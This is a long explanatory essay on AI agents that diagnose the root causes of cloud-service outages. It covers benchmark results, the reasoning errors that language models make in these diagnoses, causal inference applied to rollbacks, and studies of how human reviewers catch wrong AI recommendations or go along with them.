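The usual way to score such answers is to compare their wording with the official explanation. BERTScore, for example, uses a language model to estimate how close two texts are in meaning. Every model's top answers had an average BERTScore between 77 and 82 out of 100 for every provider. But annotators who read 375 of the causes predicted by three of the models judged only 26.4% correct. Most of the correct ones lacked detail, and seven were precise.

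In one of the failures, from July 2022, customers of Google Cloud and Google Workspace couldn't attach files to support requests. The actual cause was a configuration change in a load balancer, which spreads traffic across servers. The model's diagnosis was a failure in file uploads, "likely due to an issue with the backend service, API, or database".

That answer describes the symptom correctly and then lists almost every possible cause. It still scored well because official explanations tend to have the form "A happened because of B", and the model had copied A from the summary. An engineer in a hurry could also overrate the answer, since it mentions the right feature and sounds technical.

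The 26.4% figure is a poor guide to operational agents because they can query telemetry, whereas these models had only a brief description, and stronger models now exist. The models' output rarely flagged missing information, which is more worrying. It left the cause unnamed in only 16 of the 375 cases. The annotators found factual errors, including invented causes, in 84 of the wrong answers.

### How the reasoning goes wrong

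In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) at the University of Waterloo examined the steps that lead to a wrong diagnosis. They ran 48,000 simulated failure scenarios with six open models: Llama 3.2, Llama 3.3, two sizes of Qwen 3, Command R+ and a version of DeepSeek-R1. They gave the models prepared alerts and a map of the system instead of raw telemetry, so that errors would come from reasoning rather than data handling. The best model's three guesses included the right location and type of fault in 36% of cases on a small system and 9% on a larger one.

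They then had GPT-5 examine 3,073 records of the models' reasoning for 16 types of failure. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 30 and agreed closely. The 16 types fall into three groups:

- **General errors:** making up evidence, relying on weak evidence, putting events in the wrong order, claiming a causal link without support, fixing on one explanation too early, using an invalid argument and contradicting oneself.
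- **Errors specific to diagnosis:** misreading a metric, blaming the component that shows the symptom, blaming one copy of a service without evidence about that copy, and choosing evidence arbitrarily.
- **Errors of procedure:** keeping a belief after evidence against it, treating imagined results as real, speculating at length, repeating steps without progress and getting arithmetic wrong.

The first four general errors were the most common on average and were widespread across the models. A typical record contained about five failures in total. Arithmetic errors were rare.

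A different set of failures best predicted a wrong answer: fixing on one explanation early, repeating steps without progress, choosing evidence arbitrarily and keeping a belief after contrary evidence. When one of them was present, the model was at least 45% less likely to be right. Weak evidence was common but sometimes accompanied correct answers. Riddell and colleagues attribute this to their instructions, which required every model to give three hypotheses. A model with high confidence in its first hypothesis often added two poor ones to complete the list.

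These links don't prove that the failures caused the wrong answers. A hard incident could make a model repeat itself without making progress and also make it more likely to be wrong. The warning is useful to a reviewer either way, because the reviewer can see in the agent's record that an investigation never changed direction.

The rates are a poor guide to how current agents perform. The models in the Waterloo study gained little from investigating step by step, and the smaller ones often did worse than when they answered at once. In Bi and colleagues' newer comparison, every model run in Codex scored between 4.5 and 16.6 percentage points higher than it did with a single call. Nobody has repeated the count of failure types on those models.

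### What the tests leave out

Zhao and colleagues grade evidence about agents by its source. A benchmark can show that one method is more accurate than another, but not how well either handles unplanned failures. Replaying past incidents is more realistic, though the testers already know how each one ended. To show that an agent improves outcomes, a company has to compare results in live operation, including any harm. Zhao and colleagues found no evidence of this kind for either of the two agents in their audit that could change a system.

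Test faults are cleaner than real ones, often by design. Bi and colleagues screened 542 published cases and rejected 194, some for more than one reason. In 69, the period before the fault was not clean or another fault lay close by. In 56, neither an AI reviewer nor an automatic check found any sign of the fault in the telemetry. Another 38 had incomplete data, and 20 contained several faults. Excluding these cases is sensible because a test needs an answer that someone could reach, but on-call engineers have to deal with such incidents too, and the 87% doesn't cover them.

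Benchmarks can also be easier than they look. RCAEval, one of the largest, puts faults into only five services in each system, so anyone who knows which five can score 20% by guessing. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (2025) found that popular benchmarks were oversimplified and might exaggerate how well diagnostic methods perform. It introduced a harder benchmark with 1,430 validated failures, drawn from 9,152 deliberate faults.

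OpenRCA gives the agent less information. According to *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026), it provides no starting time for the fault and no verified period of normal behaviour, so the agent has to work out when the fault began. But it does state how many root causes each failure has. An engineer during an outage doesn't know that, and may stop looking after finding one.

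Zhao and colleagues note that telemetry from a live system is incomplete or misaligned because companies record only a sample of request traces, average their measurements over time and lose some logs, and because the clocks on different machines disagree. A clock a few seconds off could have reversed the order of events in the inventory case. The hardest dataset in Bi and colleagues' collection gives an idea of the effect. No method averaged more than 52.8% on it, and in three of its six cases, the faulty server showed no clear change, the fault left almost no trace, or another server had an unexplained burst of activity.

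Real incidents can also have several causes. Only three of Bi and colleagues' 90 cases have more than one, and none of the Waterloo scenarios do. In the payment example, the release and the retry policy may both have contributed. An agent that named either one first would get full marks under Bi and colleagues' main rule.

Sometimes the cause lies outside anything the agent can inspect. Bi and colleagues removed 14 cases in which the culprit or its data were missing. Zhao and colleagues point out that when a company's code runs on a cloud provider's machines, which the company never sees, the decisive evidence may stay inside the provider's systems. An agent in that position should report that it can't identify the cause, but the benchmarks give credit only for a correct name, not for a justified refusal.

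Finally, a test usually treats the agent as a newcomer to the system. Huang and colleagues describe an agent that wrongly blamed a server whose count of network errors had jumped more than any other measurement. That counter was always erratic under load. The true cause was an overloaded processor in another component, where the change was small in absolute terms but started from almost zero. The agent could not have learned from its general training which of this system's counters to ignore.

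Experience with earlier faults can help both engineers and agents find the right cause. At a large cloud provider that Huang and colleagues studied, an engineer saw active database sessions fall from 391 to 52 during an outage and blamed the database. Half an hour later, a colleague reported that fixing it hadn't helped. The cause was another component, whose processor use had risen from 1.6% to 98%, and restarting it restored the services. Six days later, the same engineer faced a similar alert, checked that component's processor use first and found the fault quickly. When Huang and colleagues gave agents a way to store and reuse lessons from earlier diagnoses, average accuracy across four models rose from 36.1% to 59.0%.

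## Why does a coincidence pass for the root cause, and how can an engineer tell?

The engineer who blamed the database in that outage had seen a real drop in its active sessions, but a fault elsewhere had caused the drop.

Two measurements are correlated if they tend to move together. One causes the other only if changing the first would change the second. Telemetry records correlations, and an incident produces many of them because one fault can disturb dozens of components within minutes. Agents and engineers have to find the cause among these correlations, and they tend to go wrong in four ways.

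### Four ways to blame the wrong thing

Engineers are most tempted to blame a change made just before the failure, and they're often right. In Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis*, which draws on thousands of incident reviews from 2010 to 2017, a new software version triggered 37% of outages and a new configuration 31%. But a busy system changes all day, so almost any failure will follow some change, whether or not that change caused it.

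In one case from *Failures and Fixes* (2020), a study of how engineers responded to real incidents, the responders assumed that a recent deployment was to blame and rolled it back without investigating. The rollback worked, which suggests they were right. In another, the responders found a configuration change that matched the incident in time but couldn't see how it had caused the failure. A second team found the defect in that change hours later. Timing alone is weak evidence, and a team that can't find more may lose hours even when it suspects the right change.

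A shared cause can also make two unconnected things look connected. Suppose a sale doubles an online shop's traffic at noon. The search service's processor use and checkout's response time both rise, although neither service is disturbing the other. *ExplainIt!* (2019), which describes a tool for finding causes in telemetry, calls this a fork, in which one variable drives two others. In a chain, traffic would slow search and search would slow checkout. An engineer can often tell them apart by comparing periods with the same traffic, because search and checkout will still vary together in a chain but not in a fork.

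Zhao and colleagues warn that retries, queues and calls that don't wait for an answer can make a component that is only affected by a fault look worse than the one where it started. Suppose checkout normally takes 250 milliseconds and spends 200 of them waiting for payments. Payments then slows to 900 milliseconds. If checkout abandons each call after 800 milliseconds and tries three times, the customer waits 2,450 milliseconds and gets an error. Payments now takes 4.5 times as long as usual, but checkout takes almost ten times as long, so an agent that ranks services by the size of the change will blame checkout.

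Finally, a component can look like the root cause because it produces more data. A common rule raises an alert when a measurement is more than three standard deviations from its average. A healthy measurement that follows a normal distribution triggers this rule 0.27% of the time. If a service has 10 such measurements, all independent, the chance of at least one false alert at a given moment is 2.7%. With 200, it is 42%. Even if both services are equally healthy, an agent looking for something odd will usually find it in the one with 200 measurements.

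Riddell and colleagues found a related effect when they withheld one type of alert at a time from their models. Without alerts from request traces, the share of correct diagnoses often rose, by up to seven percentage points. The trace alerts were numerous and noisy, and the models mostly used information about calls between services and made little use of other links, such as shared servers. Withholding alerts from metrics typically cut accuracy in locating the fault by 7 to 15 points. The sizes of these effects may not carry over to current agents, but more data doesn't help if most of it is noise.

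Google's Investigation Dashboards, which gather evidence for on-call engineers, show the same trade-off at a larger scale. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that adding automatic anomaly detection increased the number of findings by 195%. Each extra finding is a possible lead, but it could also be a coincidence. The dashboards cut the time to mitigate by about 44% in the incidents they supported, so the leads were useful overall, but that figure doesn't measure how many of them were causes. Google treats matching a change to an alert as a separate capability from identifying the root cause, which it considers harder.

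The opposite bias is harder to notice. A component that emits no telemetry can't look suspicious, even if it caused the failure, and Zhao and colleagues point out that reasoning can't recover what nobody measured.

### How much does a recent change prove?

A change made shortly before an incident may be weak evidence of its cause. Suppose engineers make 6 changes an hour that are unrelated to any incident, spread across a large system, and the agent looks back 30 minutes from the start of each incident. On average, that window contains 3 unrelated changes. If they arrive independently at a steady rate (a Poisson process), the chance that the window contains at least one is 1 − e^(−3), or about 95%.

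Suppose also that a change in the window causes half of all incidents. Let C mean that a change in the window caused this incident, and S that the agent sees at least one change there. If C is true, the agent is certain to see a change. If C is false, it still sees one 95% of the time. Bayes' rule gives the probability of C once the agent has seen a change:

P(C | S) = P(S | C) × P(C) / [P(S | C) × P(C) + P(S | not C) × P(not C)]

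= (1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.5) = 0.51

Seeing a change has raised the probability that a change is the cause from 50% to 51%. The agent also has to identify which one. If one of the changes is the cause, it shares the window with N unrelated ones, so a random pick finds it with probability 1/(N + 1). Averaged over the possible values of N, this is (1 − e^(−3))/3, or 32%. A change picked at random from the window is therefore the cause with probability 0.51 × 0.32, or 16%.

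The same steps give very different results if the agent considers only changes to services that could have affected the failing one, and unrelated changes reach those services only 0.2 times an hour.

| | All services | Relevant services only |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated changes per hour | 6 | 0.2 |
| Average number in 30 minutes | 3 | 0.1 |
| Chance of at least one | 95% | 9.5% |
| Chance that a change in the window is the cause, after seeing one | 51% | 91% |
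| Chance that a change picked at random from the window is the cause | 16% | 87% |

A change in the window is stronger evidence of the cause when it is unlikely to be there by coincidence. If the window contains no changes, the agent can rule out a recent change as the cause.

That depends on assumptions that may fail in practice. The example assumes that at most one change caused the incident, and that this change was always made within the 30 minutes and to a service on the relevant list. If an out-of-date dependency map misses one in five of the changes that cause incidents, an empty window still leaves a 17% chance that a change was responsible. Unrelated changes may also cluster in working hours, so an incident at 3 p.m. could have far more than three in its window.

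A wide search is unreliable even with a higher starting probability. In Google's figures, new versions and configurations together triggered 68% of outages. If 68% of incidents came from a change in the window, finding one there would raise the probability to only 69%, and picking a change from the window at random would be right 22% of the time.

An agent can do better than a random pick by blaming the latest change, but only if faults appear quickly. At 6 unrelated changes an hour, a change that causes a fault after 2 minutes is still the latest one 82% of the time. If the fault takes 20 minutes to appear, as it might with a slow memory leak, the figure is 14%. *Praxium* (2026), which describes a system for tracing anomalies to software installations, makes the same point about wide detection windows. Each test trial has five installations, only one of which causes an anomaly. The system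 uses a statistical method called CausalImpact to choose among them by how well each one matches the anomaly.

### Seeing a rollback is different from ordering one

Records of past incidents can mislead an agent about remedies in much the same way. They show how often services recovered after engineers chose to roll back, which is P(recovery | rollback). Someone deciding whether to roll back needs P(recovery | do(rollback)), the chance of recovery if they impose a rollback regardless of what led engineers to choose one in the past. The "do" is computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for an intervention.

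In a hypothetical set of 200 past incidents, bad releases caused 100, and a rollback fixes 90% of those within 15 minutes. The other 100 had different causes, and 30% of them clear up within 15 minutes whatever anyone does. Engineers are good at recognising bad releases, so they rolled back in 80 of the bad-release incidents and only 10 of the others. They saw 75 recoveries (72 + 3) in 90 rollbacks, a success rate of 83%. If they had rolled back every time, 120 of the 200 incidents (90 + 30) would have cleared up within 15 minutes, or 60%.

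An agent that copied the 83% from the records would overrate rollbacks, because that figure also reflects the engineers' judgement about when to use them. The 60% corrects for this, but only because we know which incidents in the example came from releases. In real records, someone may have guessed which ones did.

Neither percentage shows whether a rollback fixed a particular incident, because that depends on what would have happened without the rollback. *Causality-Guided Adaptive Interventional Debugging* (2020) defines C as a cause of E if E would not have occurred without C. Taken literally, this definition is too broad, since running a program would count as a cause of its crashing. The paper's debugging method therefore considers only conditions present in every failed run and absent from every successful one. Production incidents rarely offer such clean comparisons, so engineers have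 to create them.

### Four tests of a suspected cause

Engineers can start with timing, because it takes almost no effort to check. A cause can't come after its effect. In AWS's worked case, the payment gateway slowed down after checkout did, so the gateway couldn't have started the problem. Engineers should use the time a change reached the failing machines, which may be hours after someone approved the release. The delay should also fit the supposed mechanism. A wrong firewall rule blocks connections at once, while a memory leak takes time to fill the memory. Timing is much better for ruling out causes than for confirming them, since an unrelated change made in the same few minutes would also fit.

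Next, the engineer can compare the affected systems with the unaffected ones. In one incident in *Failures and Fixes*, a responder noticed that every affected system was in the same data centre, which quickly led him to the root cause. With a release, the comparison is between machines that have it and machines that don't. Suppose 20 of 100 servers run the new version and 5 servers fail, all of them among the 20. If servers failed at random, that would happen about once in 5,000 times.

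However, the 20 servers may have something else in common. Companies often send a release to one data centre first, and a cooling fault there would produce the same pattern. A fair comparison needs servers on the old and new versions in the same data centre, doing the same work. An old-version server can also fail because it depends on a new-version one, so the new version may be the cause even when servers on both versions fail.

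If two explanations remain, the engineer should look for something that one predicts and the other doesn't. In the payment example, an unlimited cache and a traffic surge both predict slow requests, so more evidence of slowness doesn't help the engineer choose between them. But the cache should keep taking more memory even when traffic falls, whereas memory use should level off or drop after a surge. Suppose the two explanations start out equally likely, and the engineer thinks there is a 90% chance of seeing memory climb as traffic falls if the cache is the cause, and a 10% chance if the surge is. Seeing memory climb then raises the probability that the cache is the cause from 50% to 90%. In the change-window example, the corresponding chances were 100% and 95%, so that evidence barely changed the probabilities.

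The strongest test is a partial rollback, in which the engineer returns a random selection of servers to the old version and leaves the rest unchanged. Both groups face the same traffic at the same time, so if only the rolled-back servers recover, neither a surge nor a general improvement can explain the recovery. The random selection brings this test close to the do-operator.

A partial rollback can fail to implicate a release that did cause the problem. If the new version has overloaded a database that all the servers share, returning 10% of them to the old version may not help any customers. The test also takes time, and the problem continues to affect customers while it runs.

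### When a rollback cures the wrong disease

Rolling back everything at once is quicker but is a much weaker test, partly because it usually restarts the software as well. Suppose a program has leaked memory for months and runs out every ten days. It fails shortly after an unrelated release, the team rolls back, and the restart clears the memory. Everyone concludes that the release was bad, but ten days later the old version fails the same way.

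According to *Causality-Guided Adaptive Interventional Debugging*, a good intervention changes one variable and leaves the other mechanisms alone. To separate the effect of the version from that of the restart, the engineer can restart a few servers on the new version and roll back a few others. If both groups recover equally and stay healthy, the restart caused the recovery. The engineer has to keep watching because the payment service would recover in both groups at first, but its memory would then start to climb again only on the new version.

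The fault may also have been fading already. People act when things are at their worst, and traffic spikes and network problems often pass without help. The change picked at random from the wide window has a 16% chance of being the cause. Suppose that rolling it back restores service within 15 minutes 95% of the time if it was the cause, and that 40% of incidents it did not cause clear up in the same period anyway. If the team rolls it back and service returns within 15 minutes, the chance that it was the cause rises to just under a third, so the team has probably blamed the wrong change.

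A partial rollback would have provided much better evidence. If the chance that only the rolled-back servers recover is 90% when the change caused the problem and 5% when it didn't, seeing that result raises the same 16% to more than 75%.

Google's AI Operator ends its work if the alert clears after a mitigation. This rule is sensible for restoring service, but a cleared alert doesn't prove that the diagnosis was right. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe a process in which an on-call engineer declares an incident mitigated, software suggests which mitigations were applied, and the engineer accepts, changes or rejects the suggestions. The answers become reference data for judging agents. Unless the engineer notices that the fault was going away on its own, a rollback that did nothing could enter the data as the right response and affect later agents.

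### Letting a causal graph do the reasoning

Some diagnostic software tries to separate causes from symptoms with a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. *Causal Inference-Based Root Cause Analysis for Online Service Systems with Intervention Recognition* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduced CIRCA, which treats a fault as an unwanted intervention that changes how one measurement behaves, and tries to identify that measurement.

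In a causal model, each measurement V depends on its direct causes, called its parents, and on influences that nobody measures. CIRCA's rule is that V points to the root cause if, during the fault, it no longer relates to its parents as it used to:

P_fault(V | parents of V) ≠ P_normal(V | parents of V)

This can rule out a service that is slow only because one it depends on is slow. If checkout has always taken 50 milliseconds longer than payments, its parent, and payments now takes 600 milliseconds, a checkout time of 650 is very slow but exactly what we would expect. The software then runs the same check on payments.

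CIRCA works through this in several steps:

- It sorts measurements into traffic, errors, latency and saturation (how much of a resource is in use). It then draws arrows from rules about system design. For example, traffic affects the other three, and a slow service makes the services that call it slow.
- It uses data from before the fault to learn what each measurement should be, given its parents.
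- It scores each measurement by the largest gap between its expected and actual values during the fault, in standard deviations.
- If both a cause and its effect look abnormal, it raises the score of the cause.

On a set of real failures, Li and colleagues found that CIRCA improved the recall of the top recommendation by 25% over the best competing method.

*Root Cause Analysis of Failures in Microservices through Causal Discovery* (Ikram, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2022) presents RCD, a method that also treats a fault as an intervention but needs no knowledge of the system's design. RCD adds an artificial variable that is 0 before the failure and 1 during it. It rules out a measurement as a possible cause if other measurements fully account for that measurement's change. To save time, it divides the measurements into small random groups, finds possible causes in each group, pools them and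 repeats until only a few are left.

Both methods depend on assumptions that a reviewer would struggle to check during an outage. CIRCA's graph must have no loops, but the payment service fails through two feedback loops. RCD assumes that no hidden variable affects two of the measured ones, which would be false if, say, an unmonitored program was slowing everything on a shared machine. Both also need the fault to visibly change the relationship between a measurement and its causes.

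Learning what is normal is also difficult, because an outage pushes a system into conditions it has never been in. Li and colleagues describe an Oracle database failure in which a count of waiting events rose above 1,000, a range with no earlier data. Retries would cause the same problem in the checkout example. A model that had learned "payments plus 50 milliseconds" would predict a latency of 950 milliseconds when the actual figure was 2,450, so it would wrongly flag checkout as the root cause. Ikram and colleagues also object to some of CIRCA's design rules, including one that links a service's latency to the traffic of the services it calls. That link holds only if the caller waits for an answer.

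Pham, Ha and Zhang (2024), in *Root Cause Analysis for Microservices based on Causal Inference*, compared 21 diagnostic methods and concluded that none stood out in all situations. Many of those that learn a graph from data and then search it did little better than picking a service at random. The graph-learning methods had particular trouble with the direction of the arrows, which distinguishes a cause from its effect.

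The table shows some of their results. The score reflects how often the faulty service appears among a method's first five guesses, with more credit for appearing early. A perfect score is 1. BARO and NSigma rank measurements by how far each has moved from its normal range, without building a graph. The last three columns are for processor faults in two demonstration applications, a shop with 12 services and a ticket-booking system with 64.

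| Method | Simulated data made for RCD | Simulated data made for CIRCA | Shop | Ticket system | Ticket system, start time 60 seconds late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARO | 0.22 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| NSigma | 0.21 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| CIRCA | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| RCD | 0.89 | 0.28 | 0.91 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Random choice | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

RCD does well on data from its own simulator but no better than chance on the ticket system. CIRCA and NSigma become far less accurate if someone misjudges the start of the failure by a minute. BARO does best on the demonstration systems but fails on RCD's simulated data.

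The comparison is somewhat unfair to CIRCA. Li and colleagues designed the method to start from engineers' knowledge, but Pham and colleagues had no map of which services call which, so they used an algorithm to infer its graph from the data. The test faults may also favor BARO and NSigma. Overloading a service's processor makes that service's own readings jump, so the biggest change is likely to be at the source. A fault that mainly affects downstream services would be harder for both methods to trace.

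*Anomaly Detection and Root Cause Analysis for Microservice Systems* (2026) repeats these findings and still describes large systems as a great challenge for causal methods. In *Root Cause Analysis of Failures in Microservices via Bayesian Root Cause Discovery*, Lee, Zhou and Kocaoglu try to use only a partial graph, which their method learns before the failure. They note that earlier methods tend to assume the full graph or require many interventions after the failure. For an engineer, a causal graph is most useful as an explicit list of the agent's assumptions about what affects what, because a colleague who knows the system can spot a missing or reversed arrow.

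### Is there a root cause at all?

Richard Cook, a physician who studied accidents, argues in *How Complex Systems Fail* that naming a root cause after an accident is "fundamentally wrong". Complex systems have many layers of defence, so a disaster usually takes several small failures, each necessary and none sufficient alone. Cook thinks people single out one failure to satisfy a social need for something to blame. Kitchen Soap's *each necessary but only jointly sufficient* (2012) brought the argument into web operations.

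The payment outage fits this description, because the release, the retry policy and whatever testing let the release through all contributed. Cook also warns that, in hindsight, the signs pointing to an incident's outcome seem more obvious than they were at the time. This is a problem for agents too, because companies judge them against causes that engineers recorded afterwards.

One reply is that engineers mean something more modest by "root cause." Surfing Complexity's *Making peace with “root cause” during anomaly response* (2020) is by a critic of root cause analysis who once tried to get colleagues to drop the term. He gave up because an engineer who says "we haven't found the root cause" during an outage means only that the system is behaving in a way nobody understands yet. He still opposes using the term in reviews after the incident.

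Another reply is to allow several causes. Zhao and colleagues do this, and Google's review template records the trigger of an outage separately from its root cause. Surfing Complexity's *Not causal chains, but interactions and adaptations* (2025) acknowledges that a guide from the UK's safety regulator doesn't assume a single cause, but still argues that root cause analysis is based on the wrong model of how complex systems fail.

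If, as Cook assumes, every contributing failure was necessary, preventing any one of them would have prevented the disaster. An engineer in the middle of an outage can therefore look for the contributor that is easiest to remove and leave the full account for later. Removing it may not be enough once the damage is under way, since an overloaded service can stay overloaded after the trigger has gone. A fix aimed at one contributor may also do little to prevent the next accident, which will probably involve a different combination of failures.

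The objection is therefore stronger against an agent's final report than against its proposed mitigation. A report that names one root cause and closes the case may leave the retry policy unchanged. A proposal to roll back the release only has to be correct that the rollback will help.

### Acting before the cause is certain

Cook also writes that everything practitioners do is a gamble, because they act without knowing the outcome. Waiting for proof is a gamble too, since the outage continues while the engineer waits. The engineer can compare the expected harm of acting now with that of waiting.

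Let p be the probability that a suspect change is the cause. Rolling it back saves an amount B if it is, and loses an amount H if it isn't. It also costs c either way. A rollback is worthwhile on average if

p × B > (1 − p) × H + c, which is the same as p > (H + c) / (B + H)

Suppose an outage costs $1,000 a minute and proving the cause would take another 20 minutes. Rolling back the right change now saves $20,000. Rolling back the wrong one distracts the team for 3 minutes, which costs $3,000. Either way, the work and brief interruption cost $500. A rollback is therefore worth trying if the chance that the change caused the outage is above 3,500/23,000, or about 15%. Even a change picked at random from the wide window, with a 16% chance of being the cause, is just above that threshold.

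Undoing one change at random has an expected gain of only about $200, and other options may be much better. Undoing every change in the window, three to four on average, covers the full 51% and gains about $7,000, if the changes are independent and each costs $500 to undo. But the team would then not know which change was the cause. It could instead spend 2 minutes, at a cost of $2,000, checking which changes touched relevant services. If that leaves one change with an 87% chance of being the cause, rolling it back gains about $16,500 on average.

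The threshold rises steeply when the rollback does harm, such as by removing unrelated bug fixes. If losing those fixes costs $15,000, bringing c to $15,500, the engineer needs to be 80% sure of the cause. If c is more than $20,000, even certainty about the cause would not justify the rollback, and the team should look for a narrower remedy, such as switching off only the faulty feature.

B also depends on what would happen if nobody acted, because it should include only the downtime that the rollback prevents. If the fault is likely to fade in 5 minutes anyway, B falls to $5,000, and with the original costs the threshold rises from 15% to 44%. In a real outage, all these figures are rough guesses, but the engineer often needs to know only whether the probability is far above or far below the threshold.

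An engineer can therefore be right to apply a mitigation that takes little effort and is easy to reverse, even when the suspected cause is probably wrong. The engineer should still record the cause as unproven, even if service returns. A permanent remedy, such as rewriting the cache, needs stronger evidence because it takes weeks and may leave the real fault in place. After the outage, the team can get that evidence by putting the suspect release back on a few test servers, sending them similar traffic and checking whether the fault returns.

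## Can engineers catch a wrong recommendation?

The tests that separate a cause from a coincidence help only if the reviewer doubts the agent enough to run them. Two rates describe how well a reviewer judges an agent's recommendations. The catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations the reviewer rejects, and the acceptance rate is the share of right ones the reviewer approves. Both have to be high, since a reviewer can reach a perfect catch rate by rejecting everything.

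A single average, such as the share of correct decisions, can almost completely hide the catch rate. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 recommendations and 900 are right. The table shows how three hypothetical reviewers would do.

| Reviewer | Catch rate | Acceptance rate | Wrong changes that run | Right fixes held up | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0% | 100% | 100 | 0 | 90% |
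| Checks some proposals | 45% | 95% | 55 | 45 | 90% |
| Checks every proposal closely | 90% | 90% | 10 | 90 | 90% |

All three make the correct decision 90% of the time, but one lets through ten times as many wrong changes as another. If p is the share of recommendations that are right, A the acceptance rate and C the catch rate, then

share of correct decisions = p × A + (1 − p) × C

When p is 0.9, a drop of one percentage point in A cancels out a gain of nine points in C. As agents improve, the average becomes an even poorer measure of the catch rate. If an agent is right 98% of the time, a one-point drop in A cancels out a 49-point gain in C.

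### What the studies of on-call engineers measured

Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that Google's single-hypothesis tool cut time to mitigate by 10% in an A/B test. In such a test, some incidents get the tool and others don't, normally at random, so that the two groups are otherwise alike.

This is good evidence that the tool helps on average, but it doesn't show what happens when the hypothesis is wrong. Perhaps engineers discard wrong hypotheses quickly and lose almost no time. Or perhaps the hypothesis is right in 80% of incidents and shortens those by 20%, but lengthens the rest by 30% because engineers chase the wrong cause. If all the incidents would otherwise have taken equally long, the average time would still fall by 10% (0.8 × −20% + 0.2 × 30% = −10%).

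The 44% reduction for Google's Investigation Dashboards is larger but harder to interpret. It applies only to "supported incidents". The dashboards rely on more than a hundred troubleshooting programs that product teams wrote for their own services, so supported incidents may mostly be ones whose symptoms a team anticipated. Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't say whether this figure also comes from an A/B test.

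Comparisons without random assignment can produce large differences. *Diviner* (2026) describes a diagnostic agent for large-scale infrastructure and compares several thousand incidents. In incidents whose records showed a call to the agent, the median time from detection to mitigation was about a third of that in the other incidents, and engineers put in about 15% less effort before mitigation. But *Diviner* acknowledges that the two groups may have differed in the kind of incident, staffing or available telemetry. The agent may have helped a great deal, but it may also have received many of the easier incidents.

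In *Nissist*, An, Yang and colleagues (2024) report much larger savings from a small experiment with that Microsoft assistant. Twenty on-call engineers, some of them new hires, each handled the same five incidents, some with Nissist and some by hand. For each incident, half the engineers used Nissist. It cut the time to mitigate by 98.93% for simple incidents and 94.85% for hard ones. At those rates, an hour's work by hand would take about 40 seconds for a simple incident and three minutes for a hard one.

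Nissist resolved 77% of the simple incidents and 53% of the hard ones without human help. An and colleagues kept engineers involved partly because an automatic planner might use the wrong tool or skip a step. However, they didn't test engineers with deliberately wrong advice from Nissist or count how often an engineer noticed a bad step. The experiment was also too small to measure this well, with only about 50 attempts using Nissist. If one suggestion in ten had been wrong, the engineers would have had about five chances to catch a mistake.

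None of these figures separates the incidents where the agent was right from those where it was wrong. A company could try to estimate the catch rate from its own approval records, but it would need many of them. If its agent is right 90% of the time, 200 proposals contain about 20 wrong ones. If engineers rejected 16 of those, the estimated catch rate would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from 56% to 94%. The company would also have to establish the true cause of every incident, including those where engineers rejected the proposal and never tried it.

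Google already has much of the data needed to measure how often engineers catch wrong recommendations. It stores every run of AI Operator and compares the agent's actions with the response that experts consider ideal. In one example, an AI judge found that the agent had misdiagnosed an incident, and filed a bug report with a plan for improving the agent. This process evaluates the agent, but Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't report how often engineers accepted a wrong hypothesis or mitigation.

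### What happens when the advice is wrong

Researchers in medicine and education have run experiments in which they knew which advice was wrong. The participants judged patients, tissue samples or exam answers rather than outages, but like an engineer reviewing an agent's proposal, they had some evidence of their own and a recommendation that might be mistaken.

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods describe one of the largest of these experiments in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They gave 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses ten past intensive care cases and asked how concerned they were about each patient. Participants did well if they showed more concern for patients who were heading for an emergency and less for those who weren't. They saw some cases without AI help and others with an AI-predicted chance of an emergency, AI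 notes highlighting relevant data, or both.

Participants did 53% to 67% better than they did without AI when its predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Performance could fall by more than 100% because the researchers measured how much higher participants rated emergencies than other cases. For example, if a nurse without AI rates emergencies 4 points higher on average, the most correct predictions would widen that difference to between 6.1 and 6.7 points. The most misleading ones would shrink it to 0.2 points or leave the nurse 0.8 points more worried about the patients who were safe.

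An average would hide this. If 90% of predictions were of the best kind and 10% of the worst, and each had the effect at the middle of its range (a gain of 60% or a loss of 108%), performance would improve by 43% on average. A hospital that checked only that average would conclude that the tool was a great success.

The nurses knew enough to catch these errors. On their own, they easily handled some cases that the algorithm struggled with, but they consistently got those same cases wrong when they saw its misleading predictions. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that this happened even when the screen also showed data that didn't support the prediction. This is a clear example of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion against contrary evidence or without looking for any.

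*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) measured automation bias in pathology. Twenty-eight experts, nearly all of them qualified pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they judged the same images again with estimates from a working AI system, which was accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. An answer counted as correct if it was on the right side of 25%, a threshold that matters for genetic testing.

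In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, the expert crossed the threshold to agree with the AI. The change corrected an error in 29 cases and introduced one in 38. Those 38 cases are about 7% of all assisted estimates, which is the automation bias rate that Rosbach and colleagues report, and it is in line with the 6% to 11% found in earlier medical research.

That 7% is a share of all 560 cases, including those where the AI was right and those where the expert was wrong from the start, so it doesn't mean that experts caught 93% of wrong advice. To find how often experts gave in to bad advice, we would have to divide the 38 by the number of cases where the AI was wrong and the expert had first been right. The rate would be 19% if there were 200 such cases and 38% if there were 100.

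The experts' average error fell with AI help, from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 when they had no time limit. But at the threshold, changing sides to agree with the AI did more harm than good. Some of these changes may not have been due to the AI. Tumour cells are hard to count by eye, and someone who estimates 24% one week could easily estimate 27% two weeks later. Every expert worked alone first and with the AI second, so there was no comparison group that repeated the task without the AI.

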